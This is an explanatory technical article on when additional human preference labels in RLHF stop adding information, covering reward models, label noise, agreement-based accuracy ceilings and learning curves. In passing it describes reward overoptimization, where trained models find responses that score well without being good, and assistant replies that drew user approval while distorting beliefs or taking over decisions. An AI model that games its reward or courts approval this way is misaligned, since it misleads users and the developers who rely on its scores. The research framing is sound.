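# How to tell when more human feedback no longer adds information about preferences

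## What preference labels are and three ways they stop being informative

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities such as tact or helpfulness, which people can recognise but cannot define in a formula.

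Human preference judgements are expensive, and some are more informative than others. Early on, almost any comparison helps. Later, a new one may repeat what the model trained on these judgements has already learned, or reflect an annotator's momentary inattention or fondness for long answers. A developer who keeps paying for judgements at that point gets a bigger dataset but no better idea of what people want. The point is hard to spot because judgements can be uninformative in several ways, and the usual measurements detect only some of them.

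### Collecting the labels

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt one annotator judged better. The annotator is usually a contractor, though chatbot companies also show ordinary users two answers side by side and ask them to choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled learning from these labels up to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. "Equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip, and incomparable pairs were left out of the data.

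Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to build InstructGPT, an early general-purpose assistant. About 40 contractors each ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these 36 labels all come from one person reading one prompt, and they overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead. The number of labels was a poor guide to how much information they contained.

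Developers now mostly buy labels from specialist vendors. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with weekly batches over six weeks and a good share of the early batches thrown away. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators with no preference still have to pick a side, and early projects that used it trained only on which response won. The winning response may also be wrong, just less so than the other.

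### From labels to a trained model

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give each response a score. Typically it is a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of the next word. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring response $A$ to response $B$ a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

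$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,A)$ is the score of $A$. The gap between two scores gives the odds that $A$ wins, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win. A score gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one in $A$'s favor means that $A$ wins 73% of the time, and a gap of four means 98%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that labels can determine only these gaps, because adding ten points to every score would change no prediction.

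Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

where $y_i^{w}$ is the response that the annotator preferred in the $i$-th pair and $y_i^{l}$ is the other one.

The loss also determines how far one label can move the model. Suppose $A$ already scores four points above $B$. If the annotator picks $A$, the pull on the gap (the slope of the loss) is about 0.02. If the annotator picks $B$, the pull is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. When the scores are equal, either choice gives a pull of 0.5. A careless mistake on an easy pair therefore moves the model more than a mistake on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which keeps every predicted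 probability between 5% and 95%.

In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price, training tends to turn up responses that score well without being good, a failure called overoptimization.

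In 2026, developers use human labels alongside AI feedback, where a language model does the grading, and verifiable rewards, where a program checks something definite such as a word limit. Human labels still matter for what no program can check. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on human labels that helps limit the longer, more heavily styled answers that AI grading encourages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks.

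### What the pipeline takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind preference labelling: the annotator has a preference between the responses, the labelling task captures that preference, and, when annotators disagree, pooling their labels recovers what they share.

The assumptions are reasonable when one response is plainly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. They are less reasonable for questions of value and taste. An annotator with no preference still has to choose an option, and survey researchers call the result a non-attitude. Even an annotator with a firm preference may be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind, because "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. The InstructGPT contractors also had to guess from the prompt alone what a stranger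 wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

Pooling labels requires several people to judge the same pair, but most InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor to save money, so nobody could see whether a second person would have agreed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what pooled labels measure when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. Even with many labels per pair, a 60–40 split might then show only which of two good answers is more popular.

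Preference labels are meant to capture intent, which is how people, on reflection, want the model to respond. Approval in the moment can differ from that. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs or taking value-laden decisions out of their hands. In the user feedback data, these conversations had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages the assistant drafted later regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up is not a comparison of two responses, and Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may really want to defer to an AI. Still, a developer who treats every thumbs-up as intent is assuming that what people approve of in the moment is always what they would want on reflection.

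### Redundant, random and misdirected labels

The next label can add nothing about intent in three ways.

A label may be **redundant** because the reward model already predicts it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one response says Canberra and the other Sydney. The reward model gives a 98% probability that the annotator will prefer Canberra. When the annotator does, the label is correct but barely changes the model.

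A label may be **random**, because the annotator would answer differently on another day. For example, an annotator comparing two pleasant, forgettable birthday poems picks the first on Monday but would have picked the second on Thursday. Such a label can change the scores a lot, but the changes have no consistent direction, so they mostly cancel out over many labels.

Feedback may be **misdirected**, meaning that it consistently reflects something other than what it is meant to measure. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One response gives the time in a sentence, and the other takes four paragraphs to give the same time. An annotator who sees length as a sign of effort picks the longer one every time. Flattery can have the same effect, and so can one person's dislike of bullet points. These biases push the labels in a consistent direction, so more labels make the reward model more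 confident in a preference that nobody intended to teach it.

Developers can misdirect annotators through their own instructions. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. They suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. If so, annotators who followed the instructions carefully would have produced the problem more reliably than careless ones.

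Each kind of failure leaves a different trace:

| Label | Does the reward model predict it? | Would the same annotator repeat it? | Does it match intent? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Different pairs, or stopping |
| Random | About half the time | About half the time | About half the time | Repeated labels, a clearer question, or dropping the pair |
| Misdirected | Not at first, but yes after enough labels | Yes | No, wherever the bias and intent conflict | New instructions, other annotators or a different question |

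The last row is difficult because biased labels can look redundant. Once the reward model has learned a bias towards length, a new label with the same bias is as easy to predict and repeat as a redundant one. High accuracy on fresh labels from the same annotators does not show whether those labels are biased or redundant. Distinguishing the two requires an outside standard, such as a consensus set of held-out pairs that several careful annotators have labelled and that the developer uses only for testing.

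A remedy for one of these problems does not fix the others either. Repeating a label helps if the annotator leans one way, say choosing $A$ three times in four, because the lean shows up in the average. If the annotator has no preference, the average only approaches one half. If the label is misdirected, repetition makes the mistake look more certain. Choosing new pairs fixes redundancy, but it can select pairs that annotators answer at random. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent humans the pairs on which those models disagreed most. This made performance worse on some tasks, and they called the rule a crude approximation. Reward models can disagree about a pair because they lack a label that would settle the question, or because no annotator could answer it consistently.

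A filter that handles only one of these problems may not improve training, as work on image classification shows. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), a workshop paper, reports an experiment in which 10% of the training labels were corrupted. Avoiding the noisy examples gave no better test accuracy than random sampling, because the filter could not skip examples that were already too easy. The fuller version, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), uses a rule that compares the current model's loss on an example with the loss of a second model trained on held-out data. Easy examples score low because the current model already gets them right, and noisy ones score low because the second model gets them wrong too. The rule also favours examples relevant to the task, but only because the held-out data resemble the task. Held-out preference labels are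 not guaranteed to do so. If they come from annotators who like long answers, a rule of this kind would favour examples that teach the model that preference.

A good enough noise model, with separate settings for each annotator and each item, might account for all of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that a response with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. The case for a noise model seems weakest for misdirected labels. It can discount an erratic annotator, but if every annotator favours length, it will count that bias as signal because nothing in the labels marks it as an error.

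### Information about what?

Preference labels are informative or uninformative only about a stated target. Labels from an annotator who reliably rejects bullet points add little to a model meant for everyone, but they would be ideal for a personal assistant built for that annotator. In Microsoft AI's audit of its training responses, 87.8% of those that broke its safety policy still scored 3 or more on the human-preference reward model's 1-to-5 scale. The labels used to train that model may have been good evidence of general quality, but they were not enough to keep unsafe responses from scoring well. Microsoft AI therefore gives any response that fails a separate safety check the lowest possible reward, whatever its other scores.

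The target also has to include whose preferences count. In the section "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list what shaped their labels: contractors mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, OpenAI's written instructions, and prompts from OpenAI's customers, who may not want what their users want. More labels collected this way could stop adding information about those contractors' preferences while much remains unknown about everyone else's. So before asking whether to stop collecting labels, a developer should write down which people, prompts and qualities the labels are supposed to cover.

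Once the target is fixed, the first check estimates the most information a single label could provide, and the second tests whether the reward model still improves as labels accumulate. The third repeats questions to the same annotators, and the fourth examines why different annotators disagree. The last two test whether the labels are misleading. One tests whether they follow style or persuasion instead of quality, and the other optimizes a language model against the labels and judges the results by a separate standard.

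## How much one label can tell, and the ceiling that sets

A label that picks one of two responses can carry at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if annotators never make mistakes. To find out how much less real labels carry, a developer can have two annotators label each of a few hundred pairs and measure how often they agree. The developer can then use the agreement rate to calculate a flip rate, the information per label and an accuracy ceiling for any reward model tested on such labels. These results depend heavily on how disagreement varies from pair to pair, which a single agreement rate does not measure.

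### From agreement to bits

Start by assuming that intent favours one response in every pair, and that each annotator independently picks the other one with the same probability $e$, the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Solving for $e$, and assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong, gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

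Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Rounding to $A = 0.73$ gives a flip rate of $e \approx 0.16$. This is well below the 27% disagreement rate because a flip by either annotator alone makes the two disagree.

The uncertainty that remains after such a label is the entropy of the flip rate:

$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

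If the two responses are equally likely to be better before labeling, the label carries $1 - H(e)$ bits. At $e = 0.16$ that is about 0.36 bits, roughly a third of what a perfect label would carry. Even a 5% flip rate removes more than a quarter of the bit. If a developer is already justifiably 98% sure which response is better, a label with $e = 0.16$ carries only about 0.03 bits. Expected information gain, used later in deciding when to stop, builds on this calculation.

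A reward model that always picked the intended response would still miss every label that an annotator had flipped, so the accuracy ceiling on single labels is $1 - e$, or about 84%. Researchers on recommender systems found the same limit with star ratings and called it the magic barrier. Users who rate a film twice often give it different scores, and no algorithm can predict ratings more accurately than that inconsistency allows.

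### When pairs differ

It is implausible that all pairs have the same flip rate. Almost everyone will prefer the answer that names the right capital of Australia, while two unremarkable birthday poems may split annotators evenly. In the extreme case, annotators split evenly on 54% of pairs and are unanimous on the rest. Agreement is then $0.54 \times 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.73$, as before. But no model can predict the labels on evenly split pairs more than half the time, so the ceiling is also 73%, eleven points lower than with a single flip rate.

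Every other mixture of pairs falls between these two cases. Let $m$ be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular response in a given pair, so that $m$ lies between one half and 1. The best possible prediction of a random annotator's label is right with probability $m$, and the ceiling $C$ is the average of $m$ over all pairs. Agreement on the pair is $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which never exceeds $m$:

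$$m - \big[m^2 + (1-m)^2\big] = (2m-1)(1-m) \ge 0$$

Averaging over pairs gives $A \le C$. For the other side, rewrite agreement on the pair as $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + (2m-1)^2\big]$. Then $2A - 1$ is the average of $(2m-1)^2$, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so $2A - 1 \ge (2C-1)^2$. Together:

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals $A$ only when every pair is either evenly split or unanimous, and it reaches the upper limit only when all pairs are equally contentious.

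When a reward model is compared with "human agreement" on two-way preference labels, raw agreement is the lowest that the ceiling on the model's accuracy can be. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. But Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, cites simulations by Richie, Grover and Tsui which found that agreement is not an upper bound.

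InstructGPT's reward models predicted the labels of the annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those annotators agreed with each other. Whether the models could still improve depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If all pairs share one flip rate, a model that matches human agreement is only about as reliable as one annotator, and it still has 11 points to gain. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, 72.4% is already about the most any model can reach. A model can also beat human agreement without superhuman judgement, by predicting the popular choice more consistently than any one annotator makes it.

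The comparison also depends on which pairs are labeled and who labels them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, reports that researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same RL-trained model. Agreement measured early in a project may therefore overstate agreement on the closely matched responses that come later. The ceiling also applies to a model that is given the pair but not the annotator's identity. A model that is given both can exceed the ceiling by learning that person's stable tastes.

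### What more labels per pair buy

If every pair has the same flip rate $e$, taking a majority vote reduces errors a lot. A majority of three annotators is wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$, which is about 7% at $e = 0.16$, and a majority of five is wrong about 3% of the time. Voting doesn't help on coin-flip pairs, where a majority of five is still equally likely to favor either response.

| At 73% agreement | Same flip rate on every pair | 54% coin flips, 46% unanimous |
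|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ceiling on single labels | 84% | 73% |
| Average bits per label | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| One label matches intent | 84% | 73% |
| Majority of three matches intent | 93% | 73% |
| Majority of five matches intent | 97% | 73% |
| Four annotators split two against two | 11% | 20% |

For the right-hand column, suppose that intent does favour one response in each coin-flip pair but annotators cannot tell which. The ceiling is lower in that column, but the average information per label is higher because the unanimous pairs carry a full bit each.

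The share of even splits among four labels, shown in the last row, can tell us which case applies. Two or three labels per pair are not enough, because three annotators would be unanimous on 59.5% of pairs in both columns. Collecting four labels on each of 300 pairs would measure the share of even splits with a standard error of about two percentage points, which is enough to tell 11% from 20%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* contains a rough version of this test. Its annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the pairs with enough shared labels, taking the most common label of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. With a single flip rate, agreement would rise to 78%, and with the coin-flip mixture it would not rise. The real pairs therefore look much closer to having a single flip rate. If the researchers lean the same way as the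 annotators on each pair, the result narrows the range for the ceiling from 72–83% to roughly 80–83%. But the study gives no margin of error for the 77%, and the result covers only one task and one pool of annotators.

Even where voting works, it is an expensive way to collect training data. At a flip rate of 0.16, three labels on one pair carry about 0.71 bits, while one label on each of three new pairs carries 1.09. The OpenAI team usually bought one label per comparison so it could cover more comparisons. Repeated labels make more sense for a consensus set, where the developer needs each answer to be right.

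### Estimating the ceiling directly

With repeated labels, a developer could estimate the ceiling pair by pair instead of using agreement. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes a method of this kind for two-way classification. It estimates the lowest possible error, known as the Bayes error, without a model, using labels that record how uncertain each answer is. In the notation used here, the Bayes error is the average of $1 - m$.

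With only a few labels per pair, people look more decided than they are. If three annotators are each equally likely to choose either response, they will all choose the same one a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the observed majority is never smaller than two thirds. Averaging the observed majorities from two or three labels per pair gives an estimated ceiling of 86.5% in both columns of the table, although the true ceilings are 84% and 73%. With five labels, the estimates are still 85% and 83%.

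Inoshita measured how much this matters in practice, using emotion labels instead of preferences. The labels came from GoEmotions, a public dataset with an average of 3.41 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated minimum error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method, and the classifier under study had an error of 38.8%. A better model could therefore remove anywhere from none to about a third of the classifier's errors, depending on which estimate is right. When Inoshita also tried removing annotators' random slips, estimates of the share of error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. The only conclusion that held under every variation was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

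The spread shrinks with simpler questions but doesn't disappear. When five annotators judged whether each message was offensive, yes or no, Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable share ranged from 41% to 64%. Preference labels are also a choice between two options, so this is probably the better guide, though the figures themselves shouldn't be applied to preference labels.

Two of Inoshita's precautions do carry over. One is to split the annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the model, so that the same labeling mistakes don't affect both. The other is to treat a model score above the ceiling as a warning. The ceiling estimate may be wrong, test labels may have leaked into the training data, or the score and the ceiling may have been measured on different tests.

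### Why single labels hide their own noise

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so we can't estimate the flip rate of a particular pair. Suppose a reward model is trained on many similar pairs, and annotators preferred the more detailed response in 70% of them. The data would be the same whether intent favoured detail every time and annotators flipped 30% of the labels, or every label was right and intent favoured brevity in 30% of the pairs for reasons the model can't detect.

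In symbols, let $p^*(x)$ be the chance that the true preference for an example $x$ is positive. Let $\mu(x)$ be the chance that a positive preference ends up with a negative label, and $\nu(x)$ the chance of the reverse. The chance of a positive label is then

$$p(x) = \big(1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)\big)\,p^*(x) + \nu(x)$$

Noisy labels can at best reveal $p(x)$, which is one number for three unknowns. A value of 0.70 fits both $p^* = 0.70$ with no flips and $p^* = 0.83$ with 20% flips in each direction. Labelling the same pair again would help separate the two explanations in the example above, because flips produce disagreement on the same pair, but the developer would still not know which side of a disagreement matches intent.

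*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing information with a small set of clean labels. It uses labels on single responses, such as likes, instead of comparisons. The method first trains a network to predict the flip rates $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response. Inverting the equation above then turns each noisy label into an estimate of the true preference. The method compares these corrected examples with the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the way of matching two collections that gives the smallest total difference. The difference between two responses is small when their meanings and preferences are similar. Training adjusts the predicted flip rates to make the total as small as possible.

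A second step trains the reward model with a loss that allows for the flips. If $\ell_1$ is the loss when the true preference is positive and $\ell_0$ the loss when it is negative, a positive label contributes

$$\tilde{\ell}_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With 16% flips in both directions, the corrected loss is about $1.24\,\ell_1 - 0.24\,\ell_0$. If the flip rates are right, its average over the possible flips equals the loss on clean labels. At 45% flips the weights grow to 5.5 and −4.5, so a single label can change the training a lot. The correction removes bias, but it cannot add information, and a label flipped 45% of the time carries very little.

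Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied by response. On HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, they measured the share of variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explained ($R^2$). With no correction it was −0.187, which is worse than always guessing the average. It rose to 0.100 when they corrected with one flip rate for all responses, and to 0.343 when they estimated a separate rate for each response. So a single average flip rate is a poor basis for correcting individual labels, even where it is good enough for a rough budget. On UltraFeedback, adding clean labels stopped helping at about 60% of the clean set, or about 3% of the training data.

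These results are less direct evidence about human noise than they seem, because the flips were artificial and the "clean" labels were the dataset's originals, which for UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The proof that the method recovers the right flip rates also assumes that each response has both liked and disliked neighbours with clean labels, which 5% of a broad dataset may not provide. Clean labels were not decisive in the comparison either. SelectiveRM, an earlier method that uses none, explained 0.286 of the variation on HelpSteer, more than seven of the eight rival methods that used them. It instead assumes that responses with similar meanings should have similar labels.

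### What a flagged label is

SelectiveRM, from much the same team (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*), also matches labels to predictions by optimal transport, but it can leave out the matches that fit worst. To decide how many to leave out, the team estimated how noisy common preference datasets are. The procedure flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (39%) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and 48% in SHP, a dataset of Reddit responses. It flagged between 1% and 6% in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

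The 39% figure for HH-RLHF is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a software package that compares each label with a model's predictions and flags labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions. This is not the same as the flip rate, because a slip is only one reason a label can conflict with the pattern the model learned from other labels. The annotator may also have an unusual taste or make a correct judgement that most annotators would miss, or the model may misinterpret the pair.

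The format of the data may explain much of the 39%. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, exactly half the number of samples in the study. Since the method scores single responses, the study probably split each comparison in two and marked the winner as good and the loser as bad. A good response that lost to a better one would then count as bad, and an accurate model would contradict that label even though no annotator had made a mistake. The three datasets with few flags all have ratings or severity levels for single responses, so they avoid this problem.

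The agreement formula also casts doubt on the 39% figure. If annotators flipped 39% of their labels at random, two of them would agree only 52% of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with them only 61% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. With a 39% flip rate, that agreement would require researchers who almost never err, but the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Pan and colleagues did not test the figure either, because they ran their training experiments on the three datasets with few flags and added the noise themselves.

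Wang and colleagues had looked for bad labels in HH-RLHF two years earlier with a different method. They trained ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the score gap (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. The team then compared the labels in a separate validation set with GPT-4's judgments. For the 500 pairs with the most negative average gaps, GPT-4's judgment matched the label only 16.4% of the time. The match rate was 54.4% for pairs with gaps near zero and 95.6% for those with the most positive gaps.

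So some of the contradicted labels look like mistakes, and those near zero look random. Flipping the labels of the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs turned them from harmful training data into useful data. But GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set, so the test favours any preferences that GPT-4 and the reward models share. If the reward models have learned a bias towards length, the labels they contradict will include those from careful annotators who picked a short, correct answer, and flipping these would corrupt some of the most informative labels in the dataset.

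Filtering labels has a mixed record. The OpenAI summarization team found that it generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful but still worth keeping, and dropping the annotators with the poorest agreement did not help. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) deliberately flipped labels in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* and found that reward models also tolerate a good deal of random noise.

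Flags become more useful once people check them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used the method behind Cleanlab to find suspect labels in ten test sets, then had people review them, and found an average error rate of at least 3.3%. A developer can do the same with preferences by mixing flagged and unflagged pairs and sending them to several careful annotators who don't know which are which. If the new labels on flagged pairs mostly contradict the old ones, the flags are finding mistakes. An even split suggests that choosing between the two responses is close to a coin flip. If the new labels agree with the old ones, the reward model is probably at fault.

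### Errors that annotators share

The arithmetic above, like any noise model, treats a mistake that every annotator makes as information. Suppose that in one pair out of five the longer response is worse, but every annotator picks it. On the other pairs they flip 16% of labels, as before. Agreement rises from 73% to 78%, and the formula now gives a flip rate of 12%, although the true rate has risen from 16% to 33%. The ceiling formula still describes how well a model could predict these annotators' labels, including the ones they all get wrong.

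High agreement is weak evidence of good labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who had not taken the screening test the first group passed, and the second group agreed with each other more often (77.3% against 72.6%). They may have been more careful or shared more habits. Agreement among OpenAI's researchers on summaries rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the rise came from noticing errors and how much from deferring to a colleague.

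Judges from outside the pool can expose an error its members share, if they don't make the same error. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, researchers choosing one of four texts agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired annotators on only 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summary choices, where random guessing would give 25%. The paper calls it "perilous" to test a model using the same group of people whose labels trained it.

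## Reading the learning curve of the reward model

The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any reward model could reach in predicting labels of a given quality. To find out whether more labels would bring a particular model closer to that ceiling, a developer can train it on growing shares of the labels already collected and plot how well each version predicts labels it has not seen. If the curve is still rising at the largest share, that suggests another batch would help. A flat curve is harder to interpret because only some of its possible causes are reasons to stop collecting labels.

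### Drawing the curve

The learning curve comes from shuffling the prompts and training a reward model on the first 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of them. Each subset contains the smaller ones, so the points differ mainly in how many labels they use. All pairs that share a prompt should stay together, because a test pair is too easy if its prompt also appeared in training. The smallest subset should have more than about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer can perform close to chance.

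To measure the learning curve, researchers can train a fresh reward model on each subset, with three to five random seeds. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses a shortcut that takes less compute. If a model sees each label only once and the learning rate stays fixed, its accuracy partway through training approximates the accuracy it would have reached with a smaller dataset.

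It helps to plot both accuracy and log loss against the logarithm of the number of labels. Log loss is the quantity that training minimises, measured here in bits. A model that always answers 50% has a loss of 1 bit per label. Uncertainty in the labels limits how much either measure can improve, even for a perfect model. If annotators flip 16% of labels on every pair, the loss cannot go below about 0.63 bits per label.

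A useful evaluation scores every model on held-out single labels, the consensus set, and tasks outside the training data. Single labels are plentiful and are the right test to compare with the ceiling. The consensus set is closer to intent, and the outside tasks show whether the model learned anything that carries over to other tasks.

Small test sets make learning curves look flat. With 1,000 test labels and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is more than accuracy improves on some datasets when the training data doubles. Testing all the models on the same pairs greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, about 3,300 shared test labels are enough to make a 1.1-point gain twice its standard error. With a separate test set for each model, each set would need about 14,000 labels.

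### What published curves look like

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports results for seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. A constant gain per doubling gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the same gain takes 8,000 new labels when starting from 8,000 and 32,000 when starting from 32,000. At that rate, five more points of accuracy would take about 23 times the data. The curve can therefore still be rising in a straight line when another batch of labels is no longer worth its price.

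Anthropic's researchers also found roughly straight lines for their dialogue data, and somewhat more regular ones when they modelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that its reward models had "not yet plateaued". The learning curve followed weekly batches from Meta's own collection, which reached 1.4 million comparisons. The figure of 2.9 million often quoted with this result also includes about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets. The prompts seem to have become harder over time, and the responses came from newer models, so the curve does not isolate the effect of quantity.

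Meta's results also show how much a curve's level depends on the test set. The helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of labels where annotators had called the winner "significantly better", but only 54.7% where they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. If such near-ties replaced clear pairs in a tenth of the test set, accuracy would fall by 2.6 points even with the same model. A developer who refreshes the test set with every batch could mistake the effect of such a drop for a plateau.

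Shen and colleagues compared learning curves for four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, using models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The datasets were HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a set of votes by users of a chatbot comparison site. Each doubling of the data brought the largest gains on SafeRLHF, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. Models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10–25% of the data, while those trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half.

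That makes HH-RLHF look far more redundant than SafeRLHF, but dataset size explains part of the difference, since a tenth of HH-RLHF and half of SafeRLHF are both around 15,000 labels. Shen and colleagues reply that LMSYS is about as small as SafeRLHF and still levels off sooner. "95% of final accuracy" also sounds closer to finished than it is. If the final accuracy is 70%, 95% of it is 66.5%, and more than a sixth of the improvement over guessing remains.

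On RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning, more data often brought no improvement and sometimes did harm. Ten thousand examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This is good evidence that the choice of data can matter more than the amount, but the best dataset varied by category. SafeRLHF did best on safety, UltraFeedback on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning. A flat curve on an outside benchmark may therefore only mean that the labels cover preferences the benchmark doesn't test. Relying on one benchmark is also risky, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that once models scored about 80 on RewardBench, further gains there did not reliably come with gains on other tests.

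A newer curve covers a much wider range. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts at each step. They had each model pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which had also supplied the labels, judged the picks. The best average score for each number of comparisons $M$ closely followed

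$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under the square-root formula, doubling the data from 300,000 would still bring about 72% of the gain from the first doubling, which started at 600. Neither formula levels off, which suggests that, with enough variety in the data, the stopping point depends mostly on price. But all the labels came from one model, so the experiment had none of the disagreement or shared bias that human annotators bring.

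### Why accuracy hides noise

In the label-flipping experiment, Shen and colleagues reported that accuracy held up until they had reversed 30–40% of the training labels, but the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5.

The earlier formula for noisy labels explains why. If annotators prefer response $A$ with probability $p$, reversing a random share $f$ of the labels changes this to $f + (1-2f)\,p$. As long as $f$ is below one half, the more often preferred response stays the same. For example, reversing 30% of the labels turns a 90% preference for $A$ into a 66% preference. A model that learns the 66% preference still picks $A$, so its accuracy on clean labels remains 90%, while its log loss on them rises from 0.47 to 0.70 bits.

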